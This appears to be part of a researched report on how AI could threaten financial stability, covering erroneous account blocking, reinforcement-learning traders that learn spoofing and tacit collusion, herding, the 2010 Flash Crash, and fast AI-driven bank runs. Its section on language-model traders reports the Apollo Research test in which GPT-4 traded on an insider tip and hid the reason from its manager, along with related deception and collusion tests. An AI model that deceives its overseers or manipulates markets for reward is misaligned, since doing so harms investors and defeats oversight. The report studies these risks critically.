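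They also considered a failure at a technology company that serves several large and medium-sized banks. If none of its clients could send payments, banks holding an average of 60% of the system's assets would be impaired.

The AI scenario could differ from all of these simulations because the faulty software might also reject incoming payments. The money would then stay at the banks that tried to send it, so those banks would not run short of money, but the people and firms expecting the payments would still go unpaid.

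### A real attack on a supplier to more than 50 banks

When a technology company that many American banks relied on did go offline, the damage was much smaller. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, used confidential Federal Reserve data to study the cyberattack, which lasted several days. They do not name the company or give the dates. More than 50 banks and other financial institutions used the company to send payments over Fedwire. When the company discovered the attack, it disconnected its own computers to limit the damage, and its customers lost their usual way of sending payments.

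The researchers compared these customers with banks that did not use the company. For each pair of sending and receiving banks, they measured how payments had changed from the same weekday a week earlier. They also compared payments from customers and non-customers to the same receiving bank on the same day, so that a general slowdown would not be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

On the first day of the attack, the company's customers sent 33% fewer payments than the comparison group, and 46% less by value. The gap in value narrowed to 20% in the middle of the attack and 18% on the last day. The researchers estimate that the attack disrupted only 0.32% of the value of all Fedwire payments on its worst day. A simple comparison with the week before shows a bigger drop for the customers as a group, 72% by value, which would put the disruption nearer 0.5%, still a tiny share of the total.

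The customers could still send some payments because they had other ways to reach Fedwire. They could type instructions into a website, or telephone the Federal Reserve, usually with no more than three payments per call. These methods were cheap but slow, and staff needed authorisation in advance. On a normal day 93% of the customers would have sent at least one payment, but on the first day of the attack only 74% did. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, and the banks used the extra hours to send some of their larger payments.

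Even so, the trouble reached banks that had never used the company. The more a bank normally relied on payments from the affected customers, the more its incoming payments fell. Smaller banks tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve and larger ones from other lenders, while the very largest used money they already had. By borrowing and by sending payments late, these banks mostly avoided passing the shortage on to anyone else. Their borrowing served as the loan that stops the chain in the previous section's clearing model. Meanwhile, money piled up at the affected customers, much as assumed in the pre-mortem. Their balances at the Federal Reserve rose by 16% relative to those of other banks.

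In the published version of the study, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) conclude that the banks' and the company's emergency plans reduced the effect by more than half, and that large banks coped better.

The two studies give such different results largely because they cover banks of very different sizes. The pre-mortem considers a stoppage at one of the five banks that together send close to half of all Fedwire payments, while the real attack hit banks that normally sent 0.7% of the total. The pre-mortem also assumes that this bank sends nothing all day, whereas the banks in the real attack found other ways to pay. It is therefore better read as an estimate of what could happen if a very large bank's emergency plans failed than as a forecast.

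An AI fault could make those plans harder to use. In the real attack, the banks' own records were sound, and staff only needed another way to send payments. If an AI had wrongly marked thousands of customers as criminals, staff with a working phone line to the Federal Reserve still would not know which customers to believe. They would have to send payments that their own screening had refused, which is a form of the shutdown dilemma described earlier.

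The emergency methods also work better for large payments. With three payments per call, staff could send a $500 million transfer to another bank within minutes, but they couldn't phone in wages for 3,000 people. The banks in the study prioritised larger payments later in the day, which was sensible because it kept more money moving. In an AI failure, the same policy might protect other banks while households waited days for their payments.

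### Whose account is blocked, and for how long

The number of blocked accounts is a poor measure of the harm, because thousands of people depend on some accounts. Suppose an AI wrongly blocks four business accounts at 10 a.m. on a Friday, and staff unblock them at 4 p.m.

A food wholesaler's account is probably the least urgent of the four. The wholesaler can't pay a farm for vegetables that day, but the farm knows its customer and will probably wait until Monday. If the block lasted two weeks, the farm might run out of money for its own bills or stop deliveries.

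A company that planned to pay 3,000 staff that afternoon could miss its bank's cut-off time for sending the wages, which may then not arrive until Monday. Some employees will have rent or loan payments due over the weekend, and those may fail even though the employees' own accounts aren't blocked. Blocking the account of a payroll firm that pays staff for hundreds of employers could delay wages for far more people.

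A small bank may keep money at a larger one and make its payments from there. If the larger bank's AI blocks that account, the small bank's customers can't send payments by that route, even though their own bank is working properly. On Fedwire, banks normally have to submit payments by 6 p.m. Eastern time. If the block lasts six hours and ends at 4 p.m., the small bank has two hours to clear the delayed payments. The Federal Reserve may agree to stay open later, but a bank has to request an extension at least 15 minutes before closing.

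If an AI blocks a broker's account and the broker cannot make a margin payment due at noon, the broker may be in default. Its clearing house can then start selling its positions to protect everyone else. Unblocking the account at four does not reverse those sales. By then, the broker's customers may have lost money, and the sales may have pushed prices down for other investors.

Banks know which accounts are important, such as those of payroll firms, and can give them special treatment, so a random error would be more likely to block a household's account. But an AI that looks for unusual behaviour might flag the important accounts as suspicious. A payroll firm, for example, receives large sums and sends them on to thousands of people within hours, much as a network of mule accounts does.

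## Could trading AI manipulate markets without being told to?

A trading AI told only to make money may learn to manipulate the market because doing so is profitable. Customers complain when an AI wrongly blocks their accounts, but a firm whose AI manipulates a market mostly sees higher profits. These look like skill, so the firm has little reason to investigate.

### What the law forbids, and why intent matters

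In spoofing, a trader misleads the market by placing an order she intends to cancel before anyone can fill it. Suppose she wants to buy 10,000 shares that cost $50 each. She offers to sell 200,000 shares at slightly above the market price. Other traders see this as a sign that the price will fall, and lower their prices to $49.95. She buys her 10,000 shares, saving $500, and cancels the large order.

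Manipulators also use false information, for instance by starting a takeover rumour and then selling. Competing traders can collude to keep prices away from the competitive level, which falls mainly under competition law. Insider trading is a separate offence and doesn't create a false price, but it is a useful test of whether an AI will break market rules for profit.

American law on spoofing depends on the trader's intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans bidding or offering in futures markets with the intent to cancel before execution. The ban is limited by intent because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. A firm that offers to buy and sell all day has to withdraw its offers whenever prices move, so a ban on cancelled orders would ban much of ordinary trading.

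Prosecutors usually prove intent from what people said or wrote. In the first criminal spoofing case, an American jury convicted Michael Coscia in 2015 after the programmer who wrote his trading software testified about what Coscia had asked for. If a program had learned to spoof by itself, there might be no such request. Its programmer and manager would have asked for and seen only profit, and a court would struggle to find that the software intended anything.

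European law relies less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, trading that gives a false or misleading signal about a price can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended. A regulator could therefore fine a firm whose program had learned to spoof, although serious criminal penalties generally still require intent. Collusion is harder to deal with in both Europe and the United States, because competition law depends on some form of agreement or coordination between firms, and two programs that have never exchanged a message may leave no evidence of either.

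### How a program could discover manipulation

A reinforcement-learning program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually comes to choose the actions that have brought high rewards. In trading, the reward is usually profit. If such a program can place and cancel orders, it may happen to place a large sell order, buy some shares and then cancel the order. If the price dips after the sell order, the program buys the shares more cheaply and becomes slightly more likely to repeat the sequence. It can learn to do this without any concept of deceit, and its reward doesn't include the losses of the people who sold too cheaply.

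Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was already worried in 2017 that trading AI could manipulate markets without being told to. According to Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, his team had reproduced spoofing in laboratory models to find out when it works. In 2020 Takanobu Mizuta, a researcher in Japan, tested whether a program would discover manipulation without instructions to do so. He ran a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful strategies and varies them, in a simulated market, and the best strategy it found was manipulation.

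Manipulation through real trades is harder to make profitable. A program that buys heavily pushes the price up, but it pushes the price down again when it sells, and it pays fees both times. It usually profits only if other traders also start buying, or if it holds something else, such as an option, that gains more than the trades lose.

### Two programs that learned to hold back

The most detailed experiment concerns collusion. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with two trading programs. Each round has a new asset that soon expires, like an option on its last day. The programs trade against "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and against investors who buy when the price looks low and sell when it looks high. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sets the price after seeing the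 total orders. The programs cannot communicate, and each is given only the asset's true value, the previous round's price and value, and its own profits.

Buying raises the price, so the two programs can both earn more if they both buy less. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
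|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Both traders would be better off buying 3,000 each, but either could then gain by buying 4,500 instead. Traders who think only about the current round therefore end up buying 4,000 each.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a score for every order size in every situation, and updates the score of the order it has just placed:

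new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result (0.01 in the main experiments), and ρ is the weight on future profit relative to present profit (0.95). A program usually chooses the order with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions of each experiment. Each session ended only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

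When there was little noise trading, the programs ended up about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. In the example above, that would be $17,500 each instead of $16,000.

The programs sustained this restraint through punishment. If the price in one round moved further than it would have with both programs holding back, both traded aggressively in the next round, which cost them both money, and then held back again. They did not react to small price movements. When the researchers tested this explanation by hiding the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

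When there was a lot of noise trading, the programs couldn't infer enough about each other's orders from prices for punishment to work. They still earned extra profits, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a large order earns 20 on average and a small one earns 18, and the program's scores for them match those averages. If it then loses 500 on a large order in one unlucky round, the large order's score falls to 14.8, ignoring future rounds. The program stops choosing large orders, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the score. A lucky gain of 500 would raise the score to 24.8, but the program would keep choosing large orders, and ordinary results would bring the score back to about 20. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, both programs become too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution.

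Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 on average, and the investors who ignored new information lost about 108. Only about a tenth of that loss came from collusion, because the programs knew more than the investors and would have earned most of it anyway.

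In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. He has a point about the learning flaw, because two traders who are each too cautious haven't conspired. Dou and his co-authors accept that this might not count as collusion by the standards of some earlier research on pricing programs. The objection is less convincing for the punishment mechanism, in which each program's restraint depends on how the other would react. The investors on the other side lose money whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

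### Traders built on language models

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts training with no information about markets, a language model has already been trained on text about insider trading and spoofing. It might therefore break the rules without needing millions of trials. But its training text also covers the penalties, and its developer has probably trained it to refuse.

In 2023 Apollo Research tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, as an investment manager at a simulated firm. The firm needed better results, and a colleague gave GPT-4 a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of trading on such tips. In many runs it made the trade anyway and hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

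*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that this does not show that the model formed its own intention to deceive. GPT-4 may have been continuing a story the researchers set up, and changing its instructions from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading greatly changed how often it made the trade. This is a good reason not to use the results to estimate how often a real AI trader would cheat. But an AI that continued the same story with access to a real brokerage account would still break the law.

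Newer tests cover more situations. *DecepEval* (2026), a set of more than 1,500 test cases, treats the original test as covering only pressure, and adds incentives, opportunities and conflicts. It compares cases with and without each of these, and shows that models differ in which ones make them more likely to deceive. *When Agents Collude* (2026) repeats the insider-trading test under five kinds of pressure. In one version, a colleague warns that regulators are watching the firm's sources closely. It also splits the job among three agents to see whether they would make the trade together and conceal the reason.

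GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its results are weak evidence of how current models would behave. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is better evidence that current agents will break rules in pursuit of a score, although it did not involve trading.

Language models can also collude. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with AI sellers in simulated auctions. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Some models were more prone to collusion than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behavior. Investigators could at least read such messages, whereas the Q-learning programs coordinated without any.

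AI could also spread false information because somebody has tampered with it. In *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an outside attacker could covertly bias the wording of AI-written credit assessments and investment advice. They measured the bias by counting favourable words, not changes in ratings. The manipulator in this case would be the attacker rather than the AI.

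### From the simulator to the exchange

Lagarde cited the insider-trading and collusion experiments in her October speech, as The Brussels Times reported, but both took place in simulations. There seems to be no public case of an AI that learned by itself to manipulate a real financial market.

This is only mildly reassuring, because few such systems have had the opportunity. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use in April 2025. A firm might also not notice that its profits came from manipulation, or might not want to publicise it.

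The closest real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, and selling petrol is very different from trading shares. Still, the study suggests that pricing programs can weaken competition outside a simulator.

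The number of competitors is probably the biggest difference between the simulated market and a real one. Dou and his co-authors mostly used two informed traders, and collusion generally weakened as they increased the number to as many as nine. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which prices became fully competitive with five or more competitors, but also a study in which adding competitors did not necessarily make prices more competitive. Hundreds of well-informed firms may trade a large company's shares, so silent collusion seems unlikely there. It is more plausible for an obscure option or bond that only a few firms trade.

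The long training would be another serious obstacle if firms had to train their programs in a live market. At one round per second during New York trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. But Dou and his co-authors point out that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets first.

*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study by Frick in which a modern method reached above-competitive prices after much less training than Q-learning needs. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that two other deep-learning methods could reach such prices without being told to.

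Training in a simulator also makes collusion harder, because a program may never have met the rivals it will face in the real market. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that pricing programs that had learned to collude in training went back to competing when tested outside their training environment. Collusion could survive if the researchers restricted the programs' strategies. It might also survive if several firms bought trading software from the same supplier, since each program could have trained against near copies of its future rivals.

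Researchers disagree about how far these results depend on crude programs. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) cites work that attributes above-competitive prices to unsophisticated programs that explore too few alternatives. Dou and his co-authors reply that the learning flaw is a general feature of reinforcement learning, and report similar results across a broad range of settings. However, their programs give each new result a 1% weight, so results more than a few hundred updates old have little effect. A program that gave each new result less weight would probably be less affected by one unlucky trade, though it would take longer to train.

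Real markets also change, whereas the simulated asset values and noise trades follow the same pattern for billions of rounds. A change in trading rules or in the mix of investors could make the punishment strategy useless. A rival could also break up the collusion by trading more aggressively, as A does in the last row of the table. But rivals don't always restore competition. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes how one firm can exploit patterns in its competitors' pricing programs and raise everyone's profits, which leaves the competitors little reason to respond.

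Surveillance works much better against spoofing than against silent collusion. An exchange can look for large orders that a trader repeatedly cancels just after trading in the opposite direction. A firm could also cut its program's reward each time the program triggers an alert, but it might then learn to manipulate the market without triggering any. If two programs collude by trading less aggressively, the records show only two firms placing modest orders.

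The experiments therefore make unprompted collusion plausible in small markets with few informed traders. They are much weaker evidence about large markets, and they don't show that regulators would miss a program that spoofed regularly.

### When manipulation threatens the financial system

The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 report that AI models might learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. It also said that collusion and other manipulation might emerge "without the human manager’s intention or awareness".

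Suppose a fund's program has bet against a government bond and gains £2 million for every 1% that the price falls. It sells £100 million of the bonds, which costs it £1 million and pushes the price down by 1%. The fall forces some leveraged funds to sell, much as British pension funds had to in September 2022, and the price falls by another 4%. The bet gains £10 million, ten times what the sale cost. Rewarding the program only for profit would encourage it to do this again.

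None of the experiments above shows an AI doing this, and Dou and his co-authors leave bubbles and crashes to future research. Severe stress is rare, so a program that learned only from live trading would have few chances to discover that it is profitable. It could still learn this in a simulator that includes crises, and a language model could get the idea from reading about 2022. By April 2026 the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and core financial markets, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. A parliamentary committee had asked the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests.

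Most manipulation makes one trader richer at the expense of others and does no wider damage. For years, bankers manipulated LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Yao and colleagues put the resulting fines at more than $9 billion. But the traders who did this for profit typically moved the rate by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and this did not itself cause a financial crisis.

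To threaten the financial system, a program would have to distort a price that many institutions depend on, such as the price of government bonds they use as collateral. The distortion would also have to be large enough to make them sell assets or raise cash urgently before anyone recognised the price as false or halted trading. Leverage makes this easier because even a small fall in price can force heavily indebted funds to sell.

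Programs that collude by trading less aggressively are unlikely to start a crisis, because their profits depend on the market continuing to work. A program that had learned to profit from market stress would be far more dangerous, but the evidence for such programs is much weaker. A manipulative program could also start a crisis without profiting from it, if many other programs reacted in the same way to its false price.

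## Could AI agents acting alike cause a crash or a bank run?

Programs that all react the same way can do damage even when nobody is manipulating the price they react to. An agent that sells after prices fall may be sensibly protecting its owner, but many such sales together can become a fire sale.

How far this goes depends on how similar the agents are. Suppose two markets each have 100 agents holding the same share, and each agent's sale lowers the price by another 0.1% of its starting value. In the first market, every agent sells once the price is down 5%. In the second, the price drop that triggers a sale ranges evenly from 0% to 20% across the agents.

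| Fall caused by bad news | Total fall if every agent sells at 5% | Total fall if limits range from 0% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 6% | 16% | 12% |

Identical agents make this market calmer after small shocks but more turbulent after slightly larger ones. Anyone who tested it only with a 4% fall would conclude that the agents were harmless. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites a similar theoretical result from Danielsson and Uthemann, that AI's speed and reliance on common data can make the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt.

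Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made a similar argument in his November 2026 speech. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. Even agents built on different models may all sell at the same moment if thousands of customers tell them never to lose more than 5%.

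### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Conventional trading programs have already caused a crash that nobody intended. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official report on it in September 2010. The report begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the share prices of 500 large American companies.

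At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size, partly managed by hand, had taken more than five hours.

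High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they started selling what they had bought. With few other buyers, they increasingly traded with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program based its selling on trading volume, so it sold faster. Under its 9% rule, those 27,000 contracts alone would lead it to sell roughly 2,400 more, even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the ones already sold.

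Other buyers withdrew. Offers to buy the E-mini shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell by about 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause and some buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

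The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading automatically because prices looked wrong, which was prudent for each firm but removed most of the remaining buyers. Some orders were then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, at a cent or less, or at $100,000 a share. By 3 p.m. most prices were back to sensible levels. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

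*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) examines the records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded and classes 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They had never been willing to hold more than a few thousand contracts in total, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

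The crash is a more worrying precedent for AI because most of the programs were doing what they did every day, and testing them one at a time might not have prevented it. There was also some manipulation. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, including on the day of the crash. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed.

### Automatic liquidations in October 2025

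On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000. Within 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. CoinGlass thought the true total was higher, because some exchanges report only part of what they close.

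Crypto exchanges let a trader put up $10,000 and control $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's stake, so the exchange's software sells the position shortly before that. No one at the exchange reviews the sale, and the trader can't ask for more time to add money. Each sale helps push the price down towards the level at which the software sells the next trader's position, as in any fire sale.

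Two other automatic rules made the crash worse. When an exchange cannot sell losing positions at a good enough price, it may close other customers' winning positions to cover the gap. A trader who owned bitcoin and had bet on a fall as insurance could lose that insurance halfway through the crash. Binance, the largest exchange, also valued some customers' collateral at the prices on its own market. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, dropped to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, so Binance's software treated some customers as far poorer than they were. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

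Neither crash became a wider crisis, for different reasons. In 2010 the value of American companies had barely changed, so anyone who realised this could profit by buying, and prices recovered within minutes. At the time, shares settled three days after a trade, so exchanges could cancel the worst trades before money changed hands. Crypto prices did not fully recover that weekend, but banks and pension funds had lent little against the positions that the exchanges closed, so the losses fell mostly on the traders themselves. A similar cascade in government bonds would be much harder to contain, because so many institutions borrow against them.

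### How a sound bank can fail

When a share price falls, late sellers get less for their shares, and the lower price eventually attracts buyers. Nothing similar slows a bank run at first, because the bank pays every customer in full until its money runs out, and those who withdraw first lose nothing.

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave the standard explanation of why this can ruin a sound bank in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In their model, a bank invests in projects that take a long time to pay off but lets customers withdraw at any time. Most customers can wait, but a few will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

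Suppose 100 customers each deposit £1,000. The bank invests the £100,000 for two years, and every £1 grows to £1.50. If it has to end an investment early, it gets back only what it put in. It promises £1,100 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and those who wait the full two years share what is left. Twenty customers need their money after one year.

| Customers who withdraw after one year | What each of them gets | What each of the others gets |
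|---|---|---|
| 20 | £1,100 | £1,462 |
| 50 | £1,100 | £1,350 |
| 73 | £1,100 | £1,094 |
| 100 | £1,100 for the first 90, £1,000 for the next, nothing for the last nine | – |

If only the 20 withdraw, the other 80 are right to wait. But a customer who expects at least 73 others to withdraw is better off joining them. Either expectation is self-fulfilling if all 80 share it. The bank is sound in both cases, and a customer who withdraws because everyone else is withdrawing isn't making a mistake.

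Nothing in the table depends on how fast customers act. It takes 73 withdrawals to make leaving worthwhile, both for an agent that can withdraw in a second and for a person who takes a day to visit a branch. Faster withdrawals mainly give the bank less time to borrow money, sell its investments at a decent price or persuade customers that it is sound.

Attention may matter more than speed. Suppose 40 of the 80 patient customers never think about their bank. At most 60 people can then withdraw, and those who leave their money in still get £1,275, so nobody has a reason to run. If an agent watches each of those 40 accounts and is ready to move the money, a run becomes possible, even if the agent is no faster than a person with a phone.

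### What AI investors did in experiments

Anand and colleagues tested how AI investors behave in a closely related situation, with an investment fund instead of a bank. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can withdraw their money early. Anyone who withdraws early gets 1, but the fund must sell 1.25 of assets to pay them, and those who stay bear the cost. The return for staying also depends on how well the fund's investments are doing, which the researchers express as a number up to 1.

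At a strength of 0.60, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody else leaves, 1.00 if 20 others leave and 0.79 if 29 do. Whatever the others do, each of the 30 investors should leave if the strength is below 0.50 and stay if it is above 0.77. In between, either outcome can be self-fulfilling, as with the bank.

The researchers first used Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, like the ones that learned to collude in the previous section. When returns were predictable, the programs all left below about 0.56 and all stayed above it. This is the best policy for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

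The researchers then added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing to those who stayed. They raised the return in good times to keep the average unchanged, so the risk should not have mattered to investors who care only about averages. But the programs now left even when the investments were strong. Staying became truly stable only when success was certain.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the study, calls this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose leaving always pays 1, while staying, if nobody else leaves, pays 2 four times in five and nothing otherwise. A program that has learned correctly gives staying a score of 1.6. Each failure cuts that score by a tenth, so five failures in a row bring it down to about 0.94, below the 1 from leaving.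 The chance of such a streak starting at any given round is about 1 in 3,000, but the programs trained for 500,000 rounds. The low score then tends to last, as it did for the trading programs of Dou and his co-authors. Each program that leaves also lowers the others' payoff from staying.

Those trading programs both profited from their caution, though, whereas here every program ends up worse off.

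The researchers also tested R1, a 2025 language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy of R1, which received the rules and payoffs in writing. The risk of failure barely affected the copies, because they worked out the average return instead of learning from bad experiences. When the investments were clearly strong, they all stayed.

In the middle range, the copies disagreed, although they were the same model with the same instructions. At a strength of 0.55, some expected the others to stay for the better outcome, so they stayed too. Others assumed the worse outcome or gave both outcomes equal odds, and left. So some of the money left the fund, and it would have been hard to predict how much.

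Giving each copy a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength removed most of this disagreement. Each copy now reasoned that everyone would leave if its own estimate fell below a threshold, which is about 0.57 under the paper's formula. Anand and colleagues see this as a possible remedy for unpredictability, but it doesn't prevent panic. Between 0.50 and 0.57, most investors leave because each expects the others to, even though they would all do better by staying.

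### Why other language models didn't follow the herd

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave language models a trading task that other researchers had given to finance professionals. The models relied more on their own information than the professionals had, and followed the crowd less.

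In the basic version of this task, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and they trade one at a time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, the others can infer that her clue pointed to 100, and the price rises to 70. If the second trader's clue points to 0, the two clues cancel out and the asset is worth 50 to him on average, so he should sell at 70 rather than copy her. Copying earlier traders isn't profitable because the price already reflects what they knew.

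In the fund, by contrast, each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay, so following the crowd can be the right decision. The language models in both studies mostly seem to have done what the task rewarded. Hansen and Lee's variations support this reading, since their models did herd when herding was profitable and they were explicitly instructed to maximise profit.

The type of system explains the rest of the disagreement. A Q-learning program learns only from its own past results, so bad luck can train it to pull out unnecessarily. A language model can work out the odds from a description, but it has to guess what others will do. Hansen and Lee's result is therefore good news about bubbles and crashes driven by imitation, but it provides little evidence about bank runs. Customers today use assistants built on language models, so the most relevant result for a bank run is that copies of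 DeepSeek's model made different choices when they had to guess what others would do.

Both experiments leave out a lot. DeepSeek's model made one decision, was told the payoffs, and could not communicate with the other copies. A real assistant would have to judge a bank from news and rumours, and might read what other people's assistants were doing. That could make agents coordinate much better, which could help or do harm.

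### A run that lasts minutes

Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's argument that an AI agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in. Barr was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve. According to CNA, 87% of contacts in the Fed's latest survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but the worries listed were cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI profits, not bank runs.

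Bank runs had become much faster before AI agents arrived. In September 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a large American savings bank, withdrew $16.7 billion over about ten days. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, announced on the evening of 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning. BTC-ECHO attributes much of the speed to smartphone banking and social media.

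If customers spread their withdrawals over ten hours that Thursday, about $70 million left every minute. Moving the whole $142 billion in ten minutes would have been about 200 times as fast, but the extra speed would probably have made little difference to Silicon Valley Bank, because people using phones were already withdrawing money too fast for it to keep up. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, which Barr led, the bank had prepared so poorly for emergency borrowing that it couldn't move its collateral to the central bank quickly enough.

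AI agents would matter more in a run on a bank that could survive if it had a day or two to borrow. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used payment records to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023, only two of which failed that month. The survivors mostly borrowed to replace the money that had left, and later attracted deposits with higher interest rates. If agents shortened a run to minutes, only loans arranged in advance would arrive in time.

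Round-the-clock payments could also end the weekend pause that regulators usually use to deal with failing banks. In 2023, American authorities had from Friday to Sunday to decide how to protect Silicon Valley Bank's customers.

### Insurance, limits and variety

Diamond and Dybvig showed in the same paper that deposit insurance removes most of the reason to run, because a customer who will be paid whatever happens gains nothing by withdrawing first. The United States insures up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, which covers nearly all households. But about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit, because they belonged mostly to companies. The 2023 payment records also suggest that large depositors, rather than many small ones, drove the runs at the other banks. The agents most likely to cause a run are therefore probably those that manage companies' cash, not the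 household assistants that banks have been trying to keep out.

Insurance doesn't remove the other reason Barr gave for moving money, a better interest rate. BTC-ECHO describes a bank that loses its deposits because software finds higher rates at a competitor, even though no customer panics. The bank could keep the money by paying more, but if it has $100 billion in deposits and pays 0.1% on half of them, raising that rate to 4% would cost nearly $2 billion a year. A bank whose money is tied up in old, low-rate mortgages might not be able to afford this for long. Its problem would then be solvency as well as liquidity, so an emergency loan wouldn't solve it.

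Transfer limits slow withdrawals, however fast customers' AI agents are. If each customer has $20,000 in a bank and can send $5,000 a day, emptying the bank takes at least four days. Limits restrain companies much less because they need to make large payments, such as wages. America's two instant payment systems cap each payment at $10 million, but software could move $42 billion in 4,200 payments within minutes if the bank allowed it.

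Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that Meta's Muse or another agent will move all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. This is reasonable for households today, because many transfers between American banks still go through in batches and most people have not given an agent control of their savings. But such agents would remove the inertia that protects banks; in the example of the 100 customers, the bank was safe as long as 40 of them weren't paying attention.

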